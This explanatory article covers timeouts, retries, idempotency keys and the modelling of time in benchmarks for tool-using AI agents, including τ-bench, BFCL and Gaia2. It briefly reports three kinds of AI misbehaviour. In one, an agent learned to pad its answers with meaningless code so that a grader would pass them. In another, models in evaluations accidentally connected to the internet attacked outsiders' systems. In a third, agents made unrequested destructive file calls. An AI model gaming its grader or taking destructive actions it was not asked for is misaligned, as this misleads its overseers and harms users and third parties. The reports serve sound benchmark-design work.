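# Latency, Timeouts, Retries and Idempotency in Test Environments for Tool-Using AI Agents

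## What happens when an agent calls a tool, and how a test world copies it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a payment service, a calendar or a command line, and reading what they return. Developers mostly evaluate agents in test environments, which are purpose-built sets of tools, data and rules, often with no live services. Tools there usually answer at once and carry out each request exactly once. Real services run on other machines, across networks that delay, lose and duplicate messages, so a caller sometimes cannot tell whether its action took place. Engineers handle this with timeouts, retries and idempotency, which makes repeating a request harmless. An agent that pays, books or deletes things faces the same problems, and a test environment that leaves them out cannot show whether the agent can handle them.

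### The path of one tool call

The model only produces text. A program called the harness prompts the model and acts on its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model replies to the prompt with either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

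Suppose a shop's agent has to charge a customer 100 dollars. The model emits a structured block with the name of a tool, say `charge_customer`, and the arguments. This does not charge the customer yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness runs the tool's code with those arguments, which sends a request over the network to a payment service. The service records the charge in its database and sends a reply back over the network. The harness turns the reply into text, adds it to the end of the prompt, and only then runs the model again.

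Any step of a tool call can fail, and the model receives only what the harness writes about the failure. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an example in which the model receives one line, "ConnectionError: the weather service API is not available (HTTP 500)", with an error flag. The result block contains the output, an identifier that matches the block to its request, and the optional error flag. It has no field for how long the call took, so the model doesn't receive that information unless the harness adds it to the text.

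### Waiting and trying again

Latency, the time between sending a request and receiving its reply, varies from call to call. A caller that waits forever ties up memory and connections, so callers set a timeout, after which they stop waiting. Marc Brooker's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, explains how Amazon sets timeouts for calls between its own services. Engineers choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1 per cent, and set the timeout at the latency that 99.9 per cent of calls stay under. About one call in a thousand then times out even though nothing is broken. If these timeouts were independent, an agent making a hundred such calls per run would encounter at least one in roughly a tenth of its runs.

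Brooker also recalls a system with a timeout of around 20 milliseconds, where a few requests failed after every new deployment. The service was healthy, but opening a new secure connection took longer than the timeout. A timeout shows that the caller's time limit ran out, but not whether the action took place.

Many failures pass quickly, so clients usually retry, meaning they send the same request again. Thousands of clients retrying together can keep an overloaded service down. Well-designed clients therefore use backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure, up to a cap. They also add a random amount to the wait (jitter) so that they don't all retry at the same moment. Harnesses can handle retries and backoff without involving the model. LangChain, a software library for building agents, offers a component that by default repeats a failed tool call up to two times, after about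 one second and then about two, with jitter changing each wait by up to 25% in either direction. If a retry succeeds, the model gets an ordinary result.

Refusals caused by rate limits are easy to handle. A service may limit how many requests it accepts in a given time or at once, and reject the excess with status code 429. The payments company Stripe, for example, allows one call at a time per customer and meter on one of its endpoints. Stripe's *Rate limits* tells callers who hit a limit on simultaneous requests to send fewer at once and retry with backoff and jitter. Retrying cannot charge anyone twice, because the service rejected the request before starting any work.

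### Three things a timeout can mean

If the 100-dollar charge times out, the harness has sent the request but received no reply, and the agent can't tell which of three cases it is in. The request may never have reached the service. The service may have charged the customer but the network dropped the reply, which is called a lost acknowledgement. Or the service may still be working and will complete the charge some seconds after the caller stopped waiting, which is called a late commit.

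| What really happened | The agent retries | The agent assumes success | The agent gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The charge never ran | The customer pays 100 dollars, as intended | The customer pays nothing, and the shop ships unpaid goods | The customer pays nothing, and the agent correctly reports a failure |
| The charge ran and the reply got lost | The customer pays 200 dollars | The customer pays 100 dollars, as intended | The customer pays 100 dollars, but the agent reports a failure |
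| The charge is still in progress | The customer pays 200 dollars once both charges finish | The customer pays 100 dollars, provided the charge does not fail later | The customer pays 100 dollars after the agent has reported a failure |

No column is right in every row. How much that matters depends on the tool. A second weather lookup does almost no harm, but a second charge costs the customer 100 dollars.

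Before acting, the agent could also ask the service for the customer's recent charges. This check, called a read-back, often helps, but the list may omit a charge that is still in progress. It may also omit a completed charge if the service is only eventually consistent, meaning that several machines hold copies of the data and a write takes time to reach them all. If the read reaches an out-of-date copy, the agent finds no charge and sends a second one. Brooker notes that eventual consistency also makes errors harder to interpret, since a request that fails with "no such customer" may succeed a moment later.

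Finding a charge does not prove that the caller's request went through either. Malcolm Featonby, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), points out in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (2021) that another process may have created what the caller finds. The 100 dollars on the list could belong to a different order. There is also a proof that checking cannot always settle the outcome, even in principle.

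### An old problem of distributed systems

People who build distributed systems, in which programs on separate machines work together over a network, faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. Until an answer arrives, the sender cannot tell whether the request was lost, the reply was lost, or the service is slow. Extra acknowledgements don't solve this, because nothing confirms that the last message arrived.

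Lower layers of the network give only limited protection against lost and duplicated requests. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, resends lost data and discards duplicates, but only within one connection between two running programs. If the connection breaks, somebody has to decide whether to send the request again, and the new connection has no record of the old one. The payment service may also pass the work on to a bank, so a prompt "received" reply confirms only that the service has received the request. Message queues sometimes deliver a message twice without an error (redelivery), so duplicates can appear even when nobody has retried.

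Engineers classify guarantees by how many times an action can take effect. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes two as relatively simple. A client that sends only one request gets at-most-once behaviour, so a customer making a 100-dollar purchase pays 100 dollars or nothing. A client that repeats the request until it receives a confirmation gets at-least-once behaviour, so the same customer could pay 100 dollars, 200 or more. AWS sample code for long-running programs uses both. It writes a user's record at least once, because a second write does no harm, and charges a payment card at most once, with retries switched off.

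The shop wants exactly-once execution, which is harder to achieve. A program can crash between doing the work and recording it as done, whichever it does first. In an earlier blog post, Brooker (2014) knew of no nice solution that covers all side effects and suspected that none exists. Brooker considered making the tasks idempotent the simplest approach that works well in practice.

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same result as doing it once. Setting a customer's address to a given street is idempotent. Charging 100 dollars is not, but it becomes idempotent if the charge is tied to request K and skipped when request K has already gone through.

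### What an idempotency key changes

K in that sentence is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller creates and sends with the request. In AWS's description, the service looks up the key when a request arrives. If the key is new, the service does the work, stores the response with the key and returns it. If the service has already processed a request with that key, it returns the stored response without repeating the work.

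This corrects the retry column of the table, so the customer pays 100 dollars in all three rows. If the charge never ran, the service has no record of the key and charges the customer for the first time. If the charge ran but the reply was lost, the retry gets the original reply. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* specifies that the first version of Stripe's interface saves the status code and body of the first response and returns them to every repeat. If the charge is still in progress, Stripe can answer with status code 409 (conflict). Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells the caller to wait and try again with the same key, because a new key can start a second operation.

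The scheme works only if recording the key and making the charge succeed or fail together, as Featonby stresses. If the service crashed after charging the customer but before storing the key, a retry would charge the customer again. If it crashed after storing the key but before charging, it would treat the retry as a duplicate and the customer would never pay.

Featonby also explains why the caller should supply the key. A service could instead treat two requests with identical contents as a repeat. That would be reasonable for two requests to create the same database table, but someone who sends two identical requests to launch a server may want two servers. A customer may likewise buy the same 100-dollar item twice in an afternoon. For agents' operations, however, AWS suggests computing the key from the inputs, by hashing the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the body of the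 request. The workflow identifier gives separate orders different keys, but two intended charges of 100 dollars within one workflow would get the same key, and the service would treat the second as a repeat, unless something in the inputs differed.

The limit on keys most likely to affect a slow agent is how long the service keeps them. Stripe keeps keys in the first version of its interface for at least 24 hours and may then delete them. Once a key is deleted, a retry that uses it counts as a new request and can charge the customer again. If a charge is still unresolved after 24 hours, Stripe advises callers to stop retrying with any key, old or new, and to find out what happened by retrieving the object, inspecting the request in its dashboard, or reading its event notifications. The second version of the interface has a 30-day window. Chargebee, a billing service, recognises repeats for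 30 minutes, while Amazon Pay stores keys indefinitely. Featonby reports that AWS keeps the key for a virtual server for the server's lifetime, plus an interval to allow for late requests.

If a request reuses an idempotency key with different parameters, Stripe, Amazon Pay and AWS's server-launching interface all return an error, because the caller may have meant something else. An ordinary program avoids this error by resending the same bytes, but a language model writes its arguments again on each call. If its second attempt words a description field differently, the service will reject it.

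A retry with the same key can also repeat an unhelpful answer. Stripe treats the outcome of a request that ended in a server error (status code 500) as indeterminate, because the charge may have gone through anyway. In the first version of Stripe's interface, a retry with the same key returns the stored 500, which prevents a double charge but leaves the agent unable to tell whether the first charge went through.

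An agent's tool call passes through several layers that can each retry, so it matters which layer makes the idempotency key. Stripe's client software can generate a key and reuse it across its own retries, but if the application calls that software again, it has to supply a stored key or the new call will get a new one. If a harness makes three attempts in all, as LangChain's component does by default, and each attempt calls Stripe's software set to two retries, one tool call from the model can produce nine requests with three different keys, and up to three charges. If all three charges go through and the third attempt returns normally, the model receives a result saying the charge succeeded, and the customer has paid 300 dollars. In a larger example from Brooker, five layers with three tries at each increase the load on the database at the bottom 243-fold.

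The model can add another layer of retries, since it may call the tool again after receiving "request timed out". The identifier on each tool call cannot serve as the idempotency key, because the second call has a new identifier. To mark both calls as one intended charge, either the model must pass the same key twice or the harness must keep track of the task.

### The same charge in a simulated world

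In a typical simulated world, `charge_customer` is an ordinary function. It looks the customer up in a database in the computer's memory, records a charge of 100 dollars and returns "success". If the agent passes a customer number that doesn't exist, the function returns an error and changes nothing. The tool is deterministic, so the same starting state, random seed and sequence of calls always produce the same responses. The effect and the reply always occur together, so the situation in the table never arises.

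Such a tool lacks four things. It doesn't model time, so a lookup and an hour-long export both return at once, and an agent gains nothing by backing off before a retry. It has no uncertain outcomes. An error always means that nothing happened, so an agent that blindly repeats every failed call does as well as one that checks first. It also declares no retry rules, such as an idempotency-key parameter, a retention period or a statement of which calls are safe to repeat, although some real tool interfaces have a place for that statement. Finally, there are no other actors to refund the charge, edit the customer's record or sell the last item in stock between two of the agent's calls, so whatever the agent has just read is still true when it acts.

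## Benchmarks whose world waits for the agent, and why they are built that way

Many well-known benchmarks for tool-using agents are synchronous, like the simulated `charge_customer`, so the world pauses while the model thinks. Designers have good reasons for leaving timing out, but most of these reasons apply much more to the unpredictable delays of real networks than to delays that the environment produces by rule.

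### How the tools work

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents as customer-service staff for an online shop and an airline, while a second language model plays the customer. Each tool is a Python function that reads or edits a database. The tool for exchanging delivered goods first checks the order's status, the availability of the new items and the payment method. If a check fails, it returns an error such as "Error: payment not found" and leaves the database unchanged. Otherwise it changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested" and returns the updated order. A second identical call returns an error because the status is no longer "delivered", so retrying an exchange doesn't change the database again.

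In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent's instructions fix the current time at 15:00 on 15 May 2024. Customers may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking it, and because the time never changes, a reservation that qualifies when the conversation starts still qualifies when it ends. Yao and colleagues left out agents that plan at length, because these might be too slow to help a customer in real time, but speed does not affect an agent's score.

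*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives tools to the simulated customer as well as the agent. In its telecom tasks, the agent works on the phone company's records and the customer operates a simulated phone, so either can make changes. However, only one of them acts per turn, and the customer never uses the phone while one of the agent's tool calls is in progress. The customer's `toggle_airplane_mode` tool would be risky on a real network, because repeating the call after a lost reply would undo the first one, but no replies get lost in τ²-bench.

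*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to simulating network trouble. Its 34 tools cover messaging, reminders, phone settings and similar tasks. If the agent tries to send a message while cellular service is off, the tool raises a `ConnectionError`. The agent then has to switch the service on, sometimes after switching off low battery mode, and send the message again. This error resembles a network failure but is much easier to handle, because it always means that the message was not sent, and waiting never fixes it. *ToolSandbox* leaves out tools such as timers, which return immediately and interrupt the agent later.

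The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil et al., 2025) ranks models by how well they call functions. Its multi-turn part uses eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel service. For *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran all 128 functions in this part and compared the state before and after each call. They found that 79 functions only read and 49 write, and that 16 of the writes were not idempotent. Copying a file was one of the 16. Deleting a file was idempotent because a second attempt failed without changing anything. None of the 128 descriptions the model receives mentions that a call deletes, sends or pays, so the agent has to guess from a function's name what a repeat would do.

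| Benchmark | What a tool call runs | Passage of time | Possible errors | Label for safe repeats | Grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench | A Python function on a database | None; the airline has one fixed date and hour | Broken rules, unknown IDs | None, but the exchange tool's description allows one return or exchange per order | The final database must equal the goal, and the replies must contain the required facts |
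| τ²-bench (telecom) | A function on company records or a simulated phone | Turns only | Errors that the function returns | None | Assertions about the final state, such as "service connected" |
| ToolSandbox | A Python function in an interactive console; a few tools call live web services | No simulated delays, no timers | Exceptions, such as a connection error that lasts until the agent changes a setting | None | Required and forbidden events during the run |
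| BFCL, multi-turn | A method of a simulated service | Turns only | Error messages and "false" status flags | None in 128 descriptions | State and results after each user turn, compared with a reference solution |

AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) simulates nine applications and grades the final database with unit tests. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, these tests also catch unrequested changes, but AppWorld does not declare its functions' effects either. A simulated tool can even report work it has not done. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of τ²-bench and three other benchmarks, found that the code for writing data in the clinical benchmark MedAgentBench changes nothing.

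### The case for leaving timing out

Benchmarks exist to compare models, so every model should face the same task. *T1-Bench* (2026), which tests service agents on jobs such as booking and cancelling, claims to be reproducible because its data is deterministic and its tools are executable. Keeping the task the same matters more for τ-bench than for most benchmarks, because τ-bench measures consistency. Its metric, pass^k, is the probability that an agent solves the same task in all of k attempts. If c out of n attempts succeeded, the estimate for one task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. The benchmark averages this estimate over its tasks.

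GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, solved about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. The database follows the same rules every time, so the drop can only come from the text that the two language models produce. Random outages would make the cause of the drop unclear. A flawless agent with a 2% chance of a fatal outage on each attempt would score only 0.98⁸, or about 85%, on pass^8.

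Without outages, it is also easier to tell whose fault a failure was. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed GPT-4o runs in the shop, traced 4 to badly written customer instructions, and classified the other 36 as the agent's mistakes. More than half of those 36 involved a wrong argument or wrong information. Barres and colleagues went further and used a program to check that each telecom task has a solution. The program runs the functions that create the problem, then those that solve it, and confirms that the task counts as solved only after the last function has run. They built 2,285 tasks this way. The check is valid only because each function behaves the same way in the agent's run as it did during the check.

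Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, shows that faults in the environment can easily be mistaken for faults in the agent. Its maintainers changed 28 tasks for version 2.1. Some tasks that no agent had solved became solvable, and the largest gains came on tasks where changes in outside software, mismatched resources or faulty task descriptions had caused the failures.

Speed and cost matter most in training, where a model may need many thousands of practice runs. A simulated world held in memory starts instantly and is easy to copy. *LEAP* (2026), a method for speeding up agents, tries proposed actions in a copy of BFCL's tools and keeps the state of the branch it commits to. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 100 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks as training data. For tasks that need a real operating system, Terminal-Bench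 (2025) introduced Harbor, software that can run thousands of containers (isolated environments, each with its own files and programs) and supply practice runs for training. With one second of real latency per call, 10,000 runs of 100 calls each would include more than 11 days of waiting. Live services are also hard to reset because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Checking the final state makes grading simple. In its guidance on evaluating agents, Anthropic notes that a booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Agents can take different steps and still leave the database in the same state, and a program can compare two databases without human judgement. This comparison requires each task to have only one correct final state. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4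 Turbo and used the results to find and fix ambiguous instructions.

Live services also change over time. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) re-tested ToolBench, a benchmark that calls a large collection of real online services, months after its release. Only 44.4% of the test calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the service was no longer available, and some because they lacked authorisation. All four methods re-run in the study had lower pass rates than those originally published. The services may not explain the whole decline, because ToolBench used GPT-3.5 as a grader and its verdicts were unstable. In three repeats, it judged 116, 122 and 132 of the same 200 tasks to be solvable.

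Guo and colleagues tested outages separately by disabling 10%, 20% or 50% of the working tools, and scores fell considerably. Their replacement for the live services first searches about 165,000 stored responses for one that matches the call. If it finds none, it tries the real service, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a response from the documentation. This keeps results stable and cuts latency. But the system matches stored responses only by tool and arguments, so a read that follows a write can return an answer from before the write.

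Finally, testing on live services can harm people outside the test. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a configuration error had connected supposedly offline evaluations to the internet, where models attacked outsiders' systems. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

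### Real time still affects scores

Designers can remove time from the simulated world, but the computers that run the test still take time and fail. The best measurements come from coding benchmarks, where agents run real programs in containers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares Terminal-Bench 2.0 results under six settings for memory and processor limits, with the same model, harness and tasks. In the strictest setup, the system killed any container that exceeded the recommended resources, even for a moment. With no limits, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than in the strictest setup, and infrastructure errors caused 0.5% of tasks to fail instead of 5.8%.

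Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Changes in the success rate were small enough to be due to chance, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. Agents could use approaches that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, where agents repair bugs in real software projects, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

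This experiment varied resources but not time. Anthropic notes that time limits also matter in some configurations. Its pass rates also seem to change with the time of day, probably because the model's service responds more slowly when it is busy, but Anthropic has not measured this effect. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives every task the same eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did, and its running times varied widely. The maintainers treat a change in an agent's resources as a change to the benchmark that requires everyone to rerun the tests.

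A harness can also exclude some waiting from the time it counts. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a time limit that counts all elapsed time. It also has a working limit, which according to UK AISI's *setting limits* excludes time spent on retries after rate limits and on waiting for shared resources. Inspect makes these retries itself when the model's provider refuses a request or fails briefly, according to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*.

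Suppose an agent needs 8 minutes of work and Inspect spends another 9 waiting out rate limits. A 15-minute time limit would stop the run early, but a 10-minute working limit would let it finish because only the 8 minutes of work count. This can change with some providers. An older version of UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* documentation lists three (Vertex, Azure AI and Goodfire) for which Inspect cannot separate out retries made inside the provider's client software. If all 9 minutes were spent on such retries, the same agent would exceed its working limit. These rules cover waiting by the harness. If the agent itself pauses for a minute before calling a busy tool again, that minute presumably counts as working time, even in an environment where backing off never helps.

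Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks are run. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. Even BFCL's simulated services read the computer's clock, so Kovalenko and Redchych had to exclude a timestamp, along with the random-number generators, before they could compare states.

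τ-bench is better protected than Terminal-Bench, since its tools run in memory and it limits agents to 30 actions instead of a number of minutes. But deterministic tools do not make runs identical, because the agent may make different calls each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words.

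### Which reasons also count against modelled timing

All of these reasons support removing uncontrolled timing: delays and failures that nobody chose or can reproduce. With modelled timing, the environment uses fixed rules and a random seed to set how long each call takes and whether its reply arrives, so the tools can be slow and unreliable but still deterministic.

Unstable services and harm to outsiders are not reasons to avoid modelled timing. A simulated payment service can lose a reply without depending on an outside company or charging a real customer. Guo and colleagues in effect modelled failures themselves when they chose what share of the tools to disable.

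A benchmark can test timing and still compare models fairly, as ToolSandbox shows on a small scale. Some models can request several tool calls at once. If a model switches on cellular service and sends a message in the same batch, the outcome on a real phone might depend on which call finishes first. In ToolSandbox, the message always fails when the environment detects such a race, so the test can expose a timing mistake without any randomness in the tools. On tasks where one tool depends on a setting that another controls, GPT-4 scored 69.2 and Claude 3 Opus 74.5, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 82.6 and 84.5. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' tendency to send dependent calls together. These models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. Gaia2 deliberately makes the model's speed part of the test by keeping its clock running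 while the model generates a response.

Blaming the agent for a failure is fair only if the agent could have avoided it. If a charge times out and the service offers neither an idempotency key nor a way to look up past charges, no agent can be sure of charging exactly once. Task designers would have to repeat the kind of check that Barres and colleagues make, but with the delays and lost replies included. Replayable fault plans, which fix in advance which calls fail and how, make such a check possible.

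Cost is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Modelled latency need not slow training, because a simulated clock can jump forward an hour instantly. Copying the world becomes a little harder, because the copy has to include the clock, the random-number generator and any requests still in progress. Running the model costs more, because it processes the whole conversation again at every step, including each extra check or retry. Kovalenko and Redchych paid $2.75 to run Claude Haiku 5.5 on BFCL's 800 multi-turn conversations and $51 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Running every task both with and without faults would at least double those costs.

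Modelled timing makes final-state grading harder, but that is not a sufficient reason to leave it out. Suppose a charge times out, the agent cannot check whether it went through, and the right thing to do is to stop and tell a person. The correct final database then contains either one charge or none, depending on what the service did, and a grader with a single goal state would fail a correct agent in one of the two cases. A charge that commits late may also appear only after grading. Designers can solve the first problem by working out the goal state separately for each case, and the second by running the simulated clock until no request is pending before they grade.

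### A double charge that disappears before grading

Final-state grading can miss serious mistakes even when the final state is clear. Suppose a customer has 500 dollars and owes the shop 100. One agent charges the customer once, which leaves 400. A second agent makes the same charge, receives a timeout, and charges again, which leaves 300. It then notices the duplicate and refunds 100, which restores the balance to 400. If the database stores only the balance and the order's status, "paid", both runs end in the same state and both pass. A real customer would have been short 100 dollars until the refund arrived. In τ-bench's shop, refunds for cancelled orders take five to seven business days unless they go to a gift card, and a rent payment could fail in that time.

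Whether a grader catches this depends on what the database records. Orders in τ-bench have a payment history. If the tools recorded each transaction there, the second agent's history would contain two payments and a refund where the goal has one payment, and the comparison would fail. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench check only selected facts, so that kind of grader would miss the duplicate unless someone had written an assertion about it. ToolSandbox lets task designers check that a database did not change between two events, which could catch the second charge if they thought to add that check. An effect ledger, a hidden record of every action that took effect, would preserve the charge in every task. It would also let a grader distinguish an agent that repaired its mistake from one that never noticed it, whereas a strict database comparison gives both zero.

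Kovalenko and Redchych measured how much BFCL's grading misses. Its checker ignores extra calls as long as the visible state and the required results are correct, so a model can delete a file and recreate it without losing credit. They replayed recorded runs call by call and withdrew credit if a run contained a destructive call that was not in the reference solution, or repeated a successful non-idempotent write. On the 200 basic conversations, the official leader, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, fell from 77.0% to 62.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and took the lead. The ranking among the 11 open models barely changed.

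Most of that loss came from unrequested destructive calls. The stronger models rarely repeated a write. Llama-xLAM-2-8B and both Claude models made no repeated writes, while the much weaker Falcon3-7B made 71. But BFCL's tools always reply, and an agent that has just read "success" has little reason to send the same request again, so the zero counts are weak evidence of what these models would do after a timeout.

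## Gaia2: a clock that runs while the model thinks

An agent working on τ-bench or BFCL can take any amount of time to think, because nothing changes until it acts. Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, has a simulated clock that keeps running while the model generates its answer, so emails arrive, goods come into stock and deadlines pass.

### The simulated phone

Gaia2 runs on Agents Research Environments, a platform Meta released with it in September 2025. *ARE* (2025), the paper that introduced both, describes a world made of apps, which are groups of tools that work on the same data, such as `send_email` and `delete_email` in the email app. Developers mark each tool as read or write, which is more information than BFCL provides about its functions. The mark doesn't show whether a call is safe to repeat, though, because sending an email, which is risky to repeat, gets the same mark as deleting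 one.

Gaia2 imitates a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. It comes in ten versions, each with the contacts, messages and calendar of a different fictional person. Each version holds at least 400,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

A time manager keeps the simulated clock. Everything that happens is an event with a timestamp, whether the agent sends a message, a friend replies or a shop adds a product. Scenario designers schedule events at absolute times or relative to other events, such as 30 seconds after the agent books a ride. They arrange the events in a dependency graph, where each event can occur only after all those it depends on. Branches that don't depend on each other run in parallel. Some events are conditions, so a scenario can cancel a ride only if the agent has booked one.

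The agent learns about these events through notifications. By default it gets one when an email or message arrives or a shop cancels an order, but not when a shop adds a product. An agent told to buy a pair of shoes as soon as they become available therefore has to keep checking the shop. The harness inserts new notifications into the prompt just before it runs the model, so the agent can't see anything that happens during a response until its next step.

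The agent can also ask for the time, wait for a set period or wait for the next notification. During a wait, the simulation jumps from one event to the next, so a scenario that spans hours can finish in minutes. To check the design, Meta rebuilt τ-bench and BFCL on the same platform without major changes.

### How thinking uses up simulated time

When the harness queries the model, it pauses the simulation and measures how long the response takes. It then moves the simulated clock forward by that amount, so any event scheduled for that interval takes place before the agent next observes the environment.

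This pause keeps outages and rate limits from affecting the score. Suppose the model's provider rejects two requests, the harness spends 90 seconds on retries, and the third request produces a response in 40 seconds. The simulated clock advances 40 seconds instead of 130. Meta also ran the test in real time and got lower scores for commercial models, largely because rate limits delayed them. It left those results out because nobody could reproduce them.

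In one Gaia2 task, the agent must message the colleagues the user will meet that day to ask who will order the cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent should order one itself. The target time for the order is 180 seconds after the messages, and the grader accepts it up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

Suppose an agent thinks for 40 seconds per step and takes six steps after sending the messages: it checks the time, reads three chats, looks up the ride options and orders the cab. The order goes through after 240 seconds, 35 seconds too late. The agent would pass if it read one chat fewer, which would bring the total to 200 seconds, or if each of the six steps took 30 seconds. An agent can wait if it is early but can't make up for being late, and even checking the time takes this one 40 seconds. If the world paused while the agents were thinking, they would all do equally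 well.

Tasks that call for an immediate reaction are harder still. Annotators give "immediately" a nominal delay of 2 seconds, so the grader accepts the action up to 27 seconds after the event that triggers it. An agent that needs 40 seconds per step can't react in time. If the event happens just after the agent has started another step, it sees the notification only after finishing that step, so its reaction can take almost two full steps. A busy agent can be sure of meeting the limit only if its steps take less than about 13.5 seconds.

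### How the grader checks actions and timing

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that compares the agent's write actions with the smallest set of writes that solves the task, as identified by human annotators. Agents can read as much as they like. The grader first checks that the agent used each write tool the expected number of times. It then goes through the expected actions in the order of the dependency graph and looks for a match to each one, failing the whole scenario if any match is missing. Details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as the body of a message. An action must also come after everything it depends on and, if the scenario sets a delay of more than one second, fall within the time window.

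Counting the writes would catch the double charge from the earlier example, in which an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one payment. The final balance is correct, but the agent has made three writes where the solution has one. But this grader, like a strict database comparison, gives no credit for noticing and repairing the mistake. It also requires tasks with only one correct set of writes.

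The grader agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs. Of the runs it passed, 99% were ones people had also labelled as passes, compared with only 53% for a language model that judged the whole run by itself. When Meta used an early version of the grader to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its answers with meaningless code that made the grader's judging model pass them. Meta fixed this by adding a check on the style of messages.

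### Better reasoning and missed deadlines

Gaia2 has 800 base scenarios, 160 for each of five abilities. Execution scenarios require long chains of writes, Search scenarios require long chains of reads, Ambiguity scenarios contain unclear or impossible requests, and Adaptability scenarios make the agent change its plan after a reply. Time scenarios have deadlines, and all can be solved within five minutes. Gaia2 adds another 320 scenarios by modifying 160 of the base scenarios in two ways. The Noise version adds disturbances, and the Agent2Agent version replaces the apps with other agents.

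Each model ran every scenario three times. All models used the same harness, in which the model writes a thought and then makes one tool call at each step. The table shows some of the success rates in per cent. The words after GPT-5 give its reasoning effort, the setting for how much it thinks before answering.

| Model | Execution | Time | Noise | Average of all seven splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
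| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 18.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | 62.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 20.1 |

GPT-5 (high) scored highest overall and on Execution, but failed every Time task in all three runs. To find out how much of this was due to slowness, Froger and colleagues repeated the Time tasks in an "instant" mode, where each action takes one simulated second regardless of how long the model thinks. GPT-5 (high) rose from 0.0% to 34.4% and overtook Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. This suggests that GPT-5 (high) could work out what to do on about a third of the tasks, but not in time. It failed the rest even in instant mode, so slowness was not its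 only problem.

The three GPT-5 rows are the clearest evidence of a trade-off between deliberation and deadlines, because they differ only in reasoning effort. More effort raised the Execution score from 31.9% to 69.2% and lowered the Time score from 5.2% to zero. Deliberation can also lower scores outside the Time tasks. When Meta limited GPT-5 (high) to 30 minutes per scenario, its score fell by about 10 points on Execution and 20 on Search.

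Claude 4 Sonnet didn't follow this pattern. Its thinking version scored higher on Execution and no worse on Time. Froger and colleagues found that thinking versions write more tokens per step but take fewer steps, which may explain why the extra thinking didn't lower its Time score. They suggest that agents should think briefly about routine steps and at length only about hard ones.

### Does the score measure the agent or its provider?

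A critic could object that the Time score measures how fast a company serves its model rather than how well the agent behaves, since the same model would score higher on faster chips without making better decisions. Meta replies that pausing the clock already removes delays from outages and rate limits, and that instant mode acts as a control. If a model does badly in default mode, the cause is slowness if it does well in instant mode and poor decisions if it does badly there too.

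This answers only part of the objection. The harness measures generation time from its own end, so the figure still includes network delay, any queue at the provider and the speed of the provider's hardware. The same open model could get different scores when served by two different companies, or by one company at quiet and busy times. This also limits reproducibility. The platform responds identically to the same calls at the same simulated times, but those times depend on measured generation times. To replay a run exactly, a researcher would have to save the measurements and feed them back in.

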